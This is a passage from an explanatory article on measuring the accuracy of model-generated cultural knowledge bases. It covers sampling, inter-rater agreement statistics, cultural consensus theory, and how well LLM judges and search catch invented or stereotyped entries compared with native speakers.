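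The usual remedy is to draw a fixed number of entries from each culture and report the results separately. To get an overall rate, researchers then weight each culture's rate by its number of entries. Suppose one country has 9,000 entries, of which 5% are false, and a small community has 100, of which 40% are false. The weighted rate is 5.4%, which is right for the collection as a whole but would badly mislead anyone who needs the entries on the community. Mango covers 11,000 cultures, too many to sample each one, but researchers could group them by region and by number of entries.

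Topics need the same treatment. In Madhusudan and colleagues' data, the answers from all five Indian regions matched for 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport but for only 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. A sample with many traffic questions would therefore make India look more uniform than one with many festival questions. Each path in CCKG belongs to one of 65 subtopics, so a sample of 50 paths left at least 15 subtopics per graph unchecked.

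Sampling whole paths causes another problem, because assertions from the same path are not independent: a judge who rejects one step of an invented ceremony will probably reject several. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of assertions, m is the average number per path, and r measures how alike the judgments within a path are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The sample from Japan's English graph had 451 assertions from 50 paths, or about nine per path. If r were 0.3, the effective sample size would be about 130, and the margin of error for the published correctness of 88.3% would rise from 3 to about 5.5 percentage points either way. This is only a rough guide, because the true value of r is unknown and some paths share assertions.

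Tonga and colleagues needed complete paths to judge coherence. To judge single assertions, it would be better to sample more paths and take fewer assertions from each. With three assertions from each of 150 paths, the judges would read 450 assertions, almost the same number as before, but the effective sample size would be about 280.

*Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a more exact version of this idea for other knowledge graphs. The method first picks groups of related statements, with larger groups more likely to be picked, and then checks up to a set number of statements from each. The average of the groups' accuracies is an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy. Checking related statements together also takes less time, since a judge who has just looked up a wedding ceremony can quickly assess another claim about it.

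*KGEval* (2016) uses the links between statements to infer whether some are correct from judgments about others. In its opening example, checking three of eight statements is enough to work out the accuracy of all eight. For a cultural knowledge base, researchers could first ask a judge whether a ceremony exists. If it doesn't, they could reject every entry about its guests, food and gifts without having each one read.

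## What does agreement between native speakers show?

An entry about weddings is better supported when two native speakers independently accept it than when only one does. Both may know the custom, but they could also agree because they tend to click "yes" or believe the same myth. Agreement coefficients correct for matches that would happen by chance, but not for those caused by a shared myth.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

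Percentage agreement is the share of entries on which two judges give the same answer. It is misleading when most entries are good. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a task in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who chose that category 95% of the time without looking at the items would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so 90% agreement on this task is slightly worse than chance.

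Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from how often each judge gives each answer:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose two judges read 100 entries. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and they split evenly on the other 8, so each judge accepts four that the other rejects. They agree on 92% of the entries. Each judge accepts 94 and rejects 6, so the expected agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa is therefore only 0.29:

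κ = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

The table compares this case with two others in which the judges also agree on 92 of 100 entries.

| Both accept | Both reject | Only judge A accepts | Only judge B accepts | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 50.0% | 0.84 |
| 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 92.0% | 0 |

When half the entries are bad, chance alone produces 50% agreement, so 92% is well above chance. When nearly all are good, chance produces almost 89%, which leaves the judges little room to do better. In the last row, judge A accepts every entry, so A's judgments provide no information about which entries are good. If both judges accepted every entry, kappa would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

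Statisticians have argued about such results for decades. Xie (2013) considers kappa unreliable as a general measure, partly because it can be low when agreement is high. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposes a more stable coefficient, AC1. For the case in the middle row, AC1 would be 0.91.

The low kappa is a useful warning because the judges are there to find bad entries in the knowledge base, and each rejected six but only two were the same. The kappa is also fragile because it depends on so few rejections. If each judge had also rejected one more of the entries that the other rejected, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. The best solution is to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.

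Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha calculates the expected disagreement from all the judges' pooled answers. For the case in the middle row, alpha is also 0.29. Unlike the basic form of kappa, alpha works with more than two judges and with missing answers, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a scale from 0 to 2, for example, researchers can count a gap of two points as four times as serious as a gap of one, or count all gaps equally. This choice can change the result considerably.

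### What the published figures show

Crowd workers rated Mango and the resources it was compared with, and Nguyen and colleagues report alphas of 0.33 for cultural relevance, 0.29 for avoiding stereotypes and 0.39 for language. An alpha of 0.33 means the workers disagreed about two-thirds as much as chance would predict. All three alphas are far below 0.67, a threshold researchers in this field often use.

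Mango's average scores may be fairly accurate despite the low agreement, because workers' mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of entries if they are mostly random. The mistakes may not be random, though, since only 33 people did all the rating and a fifth of the annotators said they did not know the cultures. Even if the mistakes are random, a developer could not rely on individual ratings to decide which entries to delete. The low agreement on stereotypes is unsurprising, because that question also covered offensive material.

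The alphas are hard to interpret for two other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify how they weighted larger and smaller disagreements. They also give a single alpha for each criterion across all the resources. Workers can easily agree that a garbled sentence from StereoKG is worse than a fluent one from Mango, which would raise the combined alpha. Agreement on Mango's entries alone could therefore be lower.

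For CCKG, Tonga and colleagues report only the average share of "yes" answers from the two judges, not how often the judges agreed on the yes/no labels. In the Indonesian-language graph, 29.3% of the answers on correctness were "no". The two judges could have agreed on every assertion, or on only 41.4% of them if they never rejected the same one.

Tonga and colleagues report that the two raters' scores for English stories had correlations of 0.72 for cultural relevance, 0.34 for coherence and 0.26 for fluency. These figures come from a different task, with ratings from 1 to 10, so they are weak evidence of agreement on the assertions. They are also averages, and the correlations differed widely between countries.

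| Stories | Cultural relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Indonesia, English | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| China, Chinese | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| China, English | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Egypt, English | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A correlation does not measure agreement, and Artstein and Poesio consider it unsuitable for that purpose. If one rater gives three stories 7, 8 and 9 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the raters give no story the same score.

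A low correlation can be just as misleading. English stories about Egypt had average fluency scores between 8.5 and 9.1 across models and prompts. When nearly all stories are fluent, small differences in taste can remove most of the correlation, much as kappa falls when nearly all entries are good. In Arabic, Llama's stories averaged about 2 for fluency and Gemma's about 5, so the raters could easily agree on which were worse. The Arabic correlation of 0.9 may therefore reflect how bad some of the stories were, so it is weak evidence that people judge stories more reliably in their own language.

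### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Even perfect agreement does not prove that an entry is true. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. But if people answer independently and do not share false beliefs, agreement is evidence of knowledge. People who know the answer will all give it, while people who are guessing will often differ.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a mathematical model called cultural consensus theory. They had in mind an anthropologist who knows neither the right answers about a culture nor which people are well informed. The model estimates both from the answers alone, using three assumptions:

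- Every question has one correct answer, which is the same for everyone in the group.
- People answer independently, so their answers match only because they know the same things or guess alike.
- Each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

Let D be the share of answers that a person knows. In the basic model for yes/no questions, people who do not know an answer say "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Two people both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. Their expected rate of agreement, M, is therefore:

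M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ 2

which simplifies to:

2M − 1 = D₁ × D₂

If two judges agree on 80% of entries, then D₁ × D₂ = 0.6. Each judge might know about 77% of the answers, or one might know all of them and the other 60%. In the second case, we couldn't tell from their answers which judge knew more. A check with two judges per country, like CCKG's, can't determine how much each judge knows because it gives one equation with two unknowns.

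A third judge solves the problem by adding one unknown and two equations. Suppose judges A and B agree on 80% of entries, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 70%. The formula gives:

- A × B = 0.60
- A × C = 0.54
- B × C = 0.40

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives A² = 0.81, so A knows 90% of the answers. B then knows about 67% and C knows 60%. A's estimate is the highest because B and C each agree with A more than they agree with each other.

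These estimates can change how researchers count votes. Including lucky guesses, A is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1. The ratios for B and C are 5 to 1 and 4 to 1. If B and C accept an entry that A rejects, a majority rule keeps it. But if true and false entries are equally common, the odds that the entry is true are only 20 to 19 under the model (5 × 4 against 19), so it needs another judge.

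### How well the theory works

Romney and colleagues tested the model on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge. Without using the answer key, the model estimated how much each student knew, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. It also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four students, two of them poorly informed, it recovered 37.

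With all 41 students' answers, the model made one mistake, on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Most students wrongly thought that its star was named Burton, so the model produced that answer, as it would for any false belief that most respondents share. Romney and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any single question, which is a serious limitation for a filter that deletes entries one at a time.

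Another problem is that judges of a knowledge base may say "yes" when they are unsure. Suppose two judges know nothing and independently accept 90% of entries. They agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the formula gives D₁ × D₂ = 0.64 and each appears to know 80% of the answers. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a calculation based on covariance, which measures whether two people say "yes" to the same questions more often than their overall rates of saying "yes" would predict. Later versions of the model, such as the one applied in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), estimate each person's tendency to guess "true".

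Open questions also help, since people who do not know an answer are unlikely to guess the same one. In a repeat of the general knowledge test, Romney and colleagues needed about five true-or-false questions to match the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question.

The more the judges know, the fewer are needed. Under the model, settling at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence takes a minimum of nine judges if they know 70% of the answers on average, and 23 if they know half. These numbers apply only if the model's assumptions hold.

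### One culture or several?

The theory can also detect when a group has no shared answer. Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews from a town in Guatemala, where people had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people sorted them by whether they were contagious, they agreed closely, and all of them considered measles contagious and arthritis not contagious.

When 23 people in a Guatemalan town decided whether each disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, they did not agree on any disease. Many writers had treated this distinction as a shared belief in Latin America, and a language model trained on their work could easily produce a confident entry about which diseases Guatemalans treat with cold remedies.

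Researchers can test whether people share one set of answers by analysing how often each pair agrees. If people differ only in how much of that set they know, a single underlying factor should explain most of the pattern. A common rule of thumb is that the strongest factor should be at least three times as large as the next. Answers about contagion met this standard, with the strongest factor explaining 69% of the variation and the next 8%. Answers about hot and cold remedies did not, with figures of 23% and 20%. The test can't be done with only two judges, because they produce only one rate of agreement.

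The assumption of one shared culture can be unfair to minorities. Suppose eight judges belong to a country's majority religion and two to a minority, and everyone knows their own community's funeral customs perfectly. The two communities give the same answer for 60% of entries and opposite answers for the rest. A majority judge and a minority judge therefore agree 60% of the time, which gives D₁ × D₂ = 0.2. Because the eight majority judges always agree with one another, the model estimates that they know almost all the answers. It then estimates that the minority judges know only about a fifth, even though they know their own community's customs perfectly.

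Later models allow for several sets of correct answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes a model that sorts people into groups with different shared beliefs. It estimates how well each person knows their own group's beliefs and how difficult each question is. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) uses a related model that infers the number of groups from the data.

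Gürkan and Suchow also use embeddings to relate similar questions, so their model can use answers about one wedding custom to predict what a group believes about a similar one. The original theory does not allow this. They report that the model works even when each person has answered few questions, which would suit a knowledge base with thousands of entries and few judges. But predicting from similar customs is a risky way to detect invented ones, because an invented ceremony can closely resemble a real one.

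These models still assign each person to one group for all questions, but a Christian in Cairo may share food customs with Muslim neighbours and wedding customs with Christians elsewhere in Egypt. Researchers could analyse each topic separately, but they would then have fewer answers for each.

### Whose knowledge counts?

No one knows everything about their own culture. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Women knew more of the names than men, and women from the same family or residential group gave more similar answers. In a Mexican town, older women and healers agreed more about diseases than younger women and non-healers. A panel of young men could therefore agree that they had never heard of a local remedy that most older women know.

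Expertise also varies by topic. Someone who knows wedding customs well may know nothing about farming rituals, which breaks the assumption that each person is equally likely to know every answer. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method tolerates fairly large differences in difficulty between questions. But suppose two city residents and a farmer judge an entry about planting rice. If the method estimated their knowledge from entries about weddings and food, it may give the farmer's answer too little weight. Researchers should estimate knowledge separately for topics that different people tend to know.

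The right mix of judges depends on what an entry claims. For an entry about what "people in Indonesia" do, judges should come from different regions, age groups, classes and religions. For an entry about Balinese Hindu funerals, two Balinese Hindus would be more useful than ten people from across Indonesia, who would mostly be guessing.

Migration complicates the choice further because emigrants may remember customs that have since changed. In *SeeGULL*, people living in a region and emigrants from that region in North America often recognised different stereotypes. CCKG's requirement that both parents be natives probably raises agreement, but partly by excluding people whose families follow different customs.

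### Why judges disagree

Disagreement can come from carelessness, unclear wording or real differences between people. Researchers can often separate these causes by repeating the question, rewording it and checking who gave which answer.

| Cause | If the same person answers again later | If researchers reword the entry | Where the disagreements occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | Little improvement | Spread over many entries, mostly from a few judges |
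| Unclear wording | The answer may change | Judges agree more | On particular entries, among all kinds of judges |
| Real variation | The answer usually stays the same | Disagreement remains | Often between regions, generations or religions |

An entry such as "People in Egypt eat dinner late" is unclear because one judge may take "late" to mean nine o'clock and another midnight. Replacing the word with a time would show whether they disagree about when people eat or only about what "late" means.

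When Boster's study asked people to name the plants again, those who agreed most with others also repeated their own answers most often, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from guessing. Someone who firmly follows a minority custom would instead repeat their own answers but disagree with the majority.

People often genuinely disagree, even about statements that seem obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings of 4,407 English statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people rating each statement. They said whether they agreed with each statement they rated and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. A majority vote would label the statement true, but an evenly divided population could easily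 produce such a narrow result.

The study also cites audits of everyday-knowledge tests in which new labels contradicted up to a quarter of the original ones. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting argue that noise explains only part of this and that people also disagree about what is self-evident. Their figures may overstate the problem for cultural entries, since some of the statements were proverbs, which are more open to interpretation than a sentence about what people eat for breakfast.

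Their pair of questions would let researchers running cultural checks separate what judges do from what they believe is usual. A person who never tips may know that most people in the country do, and a single yes/no question does not make clear which to report.

### Keeping individual labels

To study disagreement, researchers need to keep each judge's answers. In a chapter on agreement, Artstein warns that a single agreement coefficient can hide differences between annotators and between easy and difficult items. He recommends using disagreement to learn about the data as well as to decide whether an annotation scheme is acceptable.

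Suppose five judges from the north of a country and five from the south read two entries, and each entry gets five "yes" answers. All five come from the south for the first entry, but they come from both regions for the second. Both entries average 50%, but the first probably describes a southern custom and needs a narrower label. If region made no difference, all five "yes" answers would come from the same region only once in 126 cases. That is good evidence for a single entry, but among 1,000 evenly split entries about eight would show this pattern by chance, so researchers should confirm it with new judges.

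Individual labels are useful only if researchers also record details about the judges, such as their region, age group and religion. Mango's alphas and CCKG's averages cannot be broken down by these details. If the researchers still have the original answers, publishing them with the judges' details would be an easy improvement.

### Some entries are false for everyone

Disagreement between native speakers can be mistaken for cultural diversity. The "Guntur Uppala Kambam" market does not exist, so no region or generation in Guntur shops there. If two of five judges accept an entry about it, the 40% approval reflects something about the judges rather than how many people shop at the market.

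How much agreement between native speakers shows depends on the claim. Whether tipping is rude in Japan depends largely on what people there think, so a broad consensus nearly settles the question. But a majority can be wrong about facts that don't depend on opinion, such as whether most people there leave tips or whether a market exists.

When judges are asked whether a custom exists, the reasons for their answers matter more than the number of votes. One person who can name the village where a ceremony takes place, and describe the last one they attended, is better evidence than nine people who have never heard of it. But if none of the judges who said "yes" can name a place, a time or a participant, they were probably guessing. Researchers should ask for these details before they relabel a disputed entry as a regional custom. Otherwise, they may attribute an invented ceremony to a province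 where they have no judges.

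## Can a language model do the checking instead?

Checking a cultural knowledge base by hand costs far more than writing one with a model. Mango cost $112 in OpenAI fees. Crowd workers who rated a sample of it earned $0.30 for every five entries, so having three workers rate each of the 167,396 entries would cost about $30,000. Many of these workers did not know the cultures they were rating. In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) paid native speakers of Indian languages $2 per item to check synthetic training data. Checking Mango once at that rate would cost about $335,000, although its entries are shorter. An LLM judge, a language model that rates text or looks for errors in place of a person, costs very little per entry. It can also work in languages for which researchers struggle to find even two annotators.

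A model used as a judge may have the same gaps as the model that wrote the entries. Both may have learned the same myth from the web, or have no information about a village ceremony. In the *GAMBIT+* case, a Claude model accepted most of the Icelandic pairs for which an earlier Claude model had made up feminine nouns. But a model can sometimes recognise a kind of mistake that it also makes. Qwen3-235B invented many Persian idioms, but when Hosseini and colleagues asked it whether idioms were real, it accepted few fabricated ones.

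### A test of judges in four countries

The most detailed test of whether language models can check cultural content is *JuICE*, from May 2026. It uses 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B wrote the responses in English for all four countries, and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. Another model then corrected the grammar so that annotators would not spend all their attention on simple mistakes.

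The annotators were 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country. Two of them independently read each response, highlighted whatever seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Each person then checked the other's highlights, and both checked the models'. A highlighted passage counted as an error only if every person who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 passages.

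This strict rule makes the list reliable but incomplete. If only one annotator knows a regional ceremony, the list may omit a mistake about it. The annotators also came mainly from universities, and eight of the ten Koreans were 24 or younger, so the list probably omits some errors that older people would notice.

The researchers divided most errors into thin and thick, terms based on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description". A thin error breaks a rule of the language or gets a checkable fact wrong. A thick error is harder to prove, because the text can seem wrong to a local reader even when each fact is right. One response, set in Indonesia, used the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace. Among other uses, jasmine is part of funeral rituals in Indonesia, and a Javanese reader would probably take a sudden smell of it as a sign that a spirit is present.

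| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | The Indonesian word for soybeans stands in for soy milk |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it does not have |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | A product for Korean students has the English slogan "Nailed It!" |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Capcay, a stir-fry with a wet sauce, fills a pizza cone |
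| Cultural specificity error | Thick | "Religious activities" in Indonesia means Islamic study |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | The scent of jasmine is a sign of peace |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | A list of Indonesia's minority religions omits Catholicism and Confucianism |

In a knowledge base, most invented norms would count as cultural inaccuracies and most stereotypes as specificity errors, but the boundaries between the categories are not sharp. A model sorted the errors into categories, and on a sample its agreement with a person was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56). Two people agreed with each other about as much (0.59).

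### How many errors the judges found

The researchers gave ten models the same task and compared their highlights with the list. Here precision is the share of a judge's highlights that match a listed error, and recall is the share of listed errors that the judge highlights. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
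|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

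For every 100 errors on the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro highlighted about 119 passages. About 55 of those passages matched a listed error, and the model missed the other 45 errors. Companies have released stronger models since May, and the best of them may well score above 0.51, but there do not seem to be published scores for them on this test.

The recall figures overstate how well some of these judges perform, because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are closely related to the two top scorers, found many of the listed errors. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on the errors that people had found.

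The precision figures, however, are probably too low. The scoring counts a highlighted passage as a false alarm even when the judge has found a real error that nobody had noticed before. Annotators agreed with 84% to 93% of the passages that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had highlighted, depending on the country and language, but with only 64% to 87% of each other's. But the models reported a larger share of thin errors, which are easier to confirm, and some annotators may have accepted a confident explanation too readily.

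People also missed many errors. They marked an average of 2.3 per response, compared with 4.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3 for GPT-5.1, and then confirmed most of those the models had found. The researchers don't report an F1 for one native speaker working alone, so their results don't show that a model is a worse judge than a single person. People and models also found different errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 24.0% of GPT-5.1's.

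The judges' recall varied by type of error, which is the most useful result for anyone checking a knowledge base. Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies, 0.28 to 0.47 for specificity errors, and 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. If the same rates applied to knowledge base entries, a judge would miss about 30% to 60% of invented norms and more than half of stereotypes.

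Adding definitions and examples of the error categories to the judges' prompts changed F1 only slightly. Gemma 4 31B's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so its F1 rose by 0.01. F1 fell slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but their recall on thick cultural errors rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. A developer who plans to have people review the highlights might accept that trade. When the prompt included examples of only thin errors, Gemma became worse at finding most kinds of thick error.

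Models adapted to a particular region did no better. On responses in Indonesian, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted for Indonesia had an F1 of 0.15, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.5. The regional model is small, so this is weak evidence about what a large one could do.

### Checking entries by searching

A judge could look claims up instead of relying on what it learned in training. *JuICE* tested this by having Gemma 4 31B extract the cultural claims that each sentence implies. For example, a sentence about a Bangladeshi woman hurrying downstairs to a meal of paratha implies that paratha is a common breakfast in Bangladesh and that houses there often have more than one storey. The model then compared each claim with Wikipedia articles about the country or with Google results, and every unsupported claim counted as an error.

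The program's F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, lower than for any of the ten judges. With Wikipedia, it found no support for 73% of the 15,134 claims, though native speakers had no objection to most of these. With Google Search, it found support for 80% of the claims and caught only 9% of the listed errors.

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of search, because many of the listed errors concern language. The program also found cultural claims in only 9,957 of the 33,621 sentences, so it could not flag anything in the others. But in 2,122 sentences, Google's results supported a claim in a passage that native speakers had marked as wrong. One response correctly defined *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used it as though it were specifically about mourning the dead. A search can confirm the definition without revealing the misuse.

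Written sources miss many tacit norms because people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. One response claimed that Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles. Korean annotators recognised this as wrong, but a search is unlikely to find a page that contradicts it. Chitale and colleagues add that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban practices over those of rural and minority communities in India. An entry with no supporting source could therefore be either invented or undocumented, as with the unverifiable claims in LLMpedia.

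Comparing responses with a database of known norms has a similar weakness. Of 210 responses based on CultureBank entries, 98 expressed the relevant norm, but those 98 still contained an average of six errors each.

### Better results for model judges

Other studies report much closer agreement between models and people. Tonga and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same stories as their human annotators. For stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic, its scores for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence correlated with people's scores at 0.7 to 0.9. For English stories, the correlation for cultural relevance was only 0.4 or 0.5. For the fluency of English stories about Egypt, it was −0.6, so GPT-4o tended to give higher scores to the stories that people scored lower.

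Tonga and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o agrees with people when people agree with one another. This explanation fits the scores for fluency but not those for cultural relevance. For English stories about Egypt and China, the two human raters' relevance scores had a correlation of 0.9, while GPT-4o's correlations with them were 0.4 and 0.5. The high correlations for Arabic, like the human raters' agreement with each other, may largely reflect how bad some of the stories were. A correlation between overall scores also doesn't show whether GPT-4o can identify the false detail in a story.

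In UPDESH, GPT-4o and native speakers of five Indian languages rated 2,000 items on the same scales. They agreed on 96% to 98% of judgments about toxicity, but on only 45% to 60% of those about fluency or about whether a character stayed consistent. The high agreement on toxicity is almost no evidence that GPT-4o can find toxic text, because there was so little of it. In a manual check of 500 samples, people flagged only one for problematic content, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 99.8% of the time.

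Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained a judge specifically to find cultural errors. They took material from nine existing cultural datasets, treated it as correct, and made faulty versions by choosing wrong answers or having a model insert mistakes. One faulty item gives Christmas as the most important family holiday in China. They fine-tuned two open models on the resulting data. The better one, based on Gemma 3 27B, was right about 80% of the time on a test set in which about half the items contained errors, and it outperformed GPT-5 by more than 10 percentage points. It flagged 72% of the faulty items and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones.

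Training clearly helped, and on most of the nine datasets the trained model still beat the untrained one when the researchers left that dataset out of training. Leiter and colleagues describe the entries in one of the nine, Mango, as verified by human workers, but those workers rated a sample of only 300, and not all of their ratings were favourable. The judge therefore learned to approve entries that nobody had checked, including any invented norms among them, so using it to check Mango would be circular. Leiter and colleagues also acknowledge that the inserted mistakes may not match the errors people really make.

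A language model can judge the quality of text in a language well but still be poor at judging whether the text is culturally accurate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends testing the two abilities separately. Uzor and colleagues found such a gap in Igbo when they used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Its agreement with a native speaker was high for language quality (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but barely above chance for cultural accuracy (0.11). The model's average accuracy score was 0.57 out of 2, compared with 0.05 from the native speaker.

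Language models sometimes give lower scores than people do, so researchers can't correct a model's scores by assuming they are always too high. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language teaching, compared scores from GPT-5.2 and native speakers of ten African languages on 100 samples, and the native speakers consistently gave higher scores on most criteria.

### Are short entries easier to judge?

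The responses in *JuICE* could be up to 400 words long, while a typical knowledge-base entry is one sentence. A second experiment in the same study is closer to checking such an entry. The judge saw the request and the full response, but only had to decide whether one target sentence contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was 0.57, slightly higher than in the first experiment. GPT-5.5's stayed at 0.50, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 0.44 to 0.37. Judging a single sentence therefore doesn't solve much of the problem.

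This experiment also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 85% of the sentences but found only 24% of the faulty ones. The published scores imply that about 18% of the sentences contained a listed error, so a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82% of the time.

Another advantage of entries is that their claims are explicit. The response about jasmine only implies something about Indonesia, but an entry would read "In Indonesia, the scent of jasmine is a sign of peace". A model might reject that sentence if asked about it directly. In TALES, models could often answer questions about facts they had got wrong in their own stories, so asking directly seems to help.

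Having a reference answer probably helps even more. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,191 riddles with short reference answers from native speakers in 62 communities. Two LLM judges that scored other models' answers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81. With a reference answer, much of a judge's task is deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. A new entry about a wedding in Sulawesi has no reference answer, and if it had one, there would be little need to generate it.

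Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare an LLM judge with native speakers on the entries of a model-written knowledge base. Much of the material for one already exists. Native speakers judged 2,943 assertions for the CCKG audit, so researchers could have several current models judge the same assertions and count how many of those the speakers rejected each model also rejects.

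### Models flag, people decide

Models are more useful as a first reader than as a replacement for native speakers. The model reads every entry and flags the doubtful ones, and people who know the culture decide what to do with those. The table applies two judges' published error rates to a made-up collection of 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in the single-sentence experiment imply that it wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the sentences without a listed error.

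| | Rates from ExCAM | Rates from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries flagged | 72 of 100 | 53 of 100 |
| Correct entries flagged | 117 of 900 | 68 of 900 |
| Entries for people to read | 189 | 121 |
| Wrong entries among those passed | 28 of 811 (3.5%) | 47 of 879 (5.3%) |

People would have to read only 12% to 19% of the collection, and the unread entries would contain errors at a third to a half of the original rate. But most of the flagged entries would be correct. ExCAM's precision would be only 38%, because correct entries are far more common here than in its test set. If the developers deleted every flagged entry without human review, they would lose 68 or 117 correct ones, which could easily include the local customs that models are least reliable on.

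The developers can't learn how many wrong entries the model passed by looking only at the flagged ones. Google's check of the least-searched items had the same problem, because nobody read the rest. Native speakers need to read a random sample of the passed entries too, mixed in with flagged ones, without knowing which are which. They should also give their own answer before seeing the model's explanation, which might sway them. If 5.3% of the passed entries are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 16 wrong ones, and the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

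An overall figure can hide poor results for small cultures. It can also hide a judge's failure to catch most stereotypes if the judge catches most invented dishes, so the developers also need separate samples for each type of error. They need to repeat the measurement whenever they change the judge or the model that writes the entries, since a new model may make mistakes that the old judge cannot detect.

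A second judge from a different company would catch some of the errors the first one misses, but perhaps not many. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. If the same were true here, a second judge would reduce Gemini's 47 missed entries to about 31, and it would add false alarms. Entries on which the judges disagree are good ones to send to people, but there may be many of them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports particularly weak agreement between models on cultural sensitivity. Entries that both judges approve still belong in the pool from which people draw their random sample.

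With this method, a project needs fewer judgments from native speakers, but it still needs some. If no annotators are available for a language, developers can't measure how many errors the judge model misses, so they don't know how reliable its approvals are.
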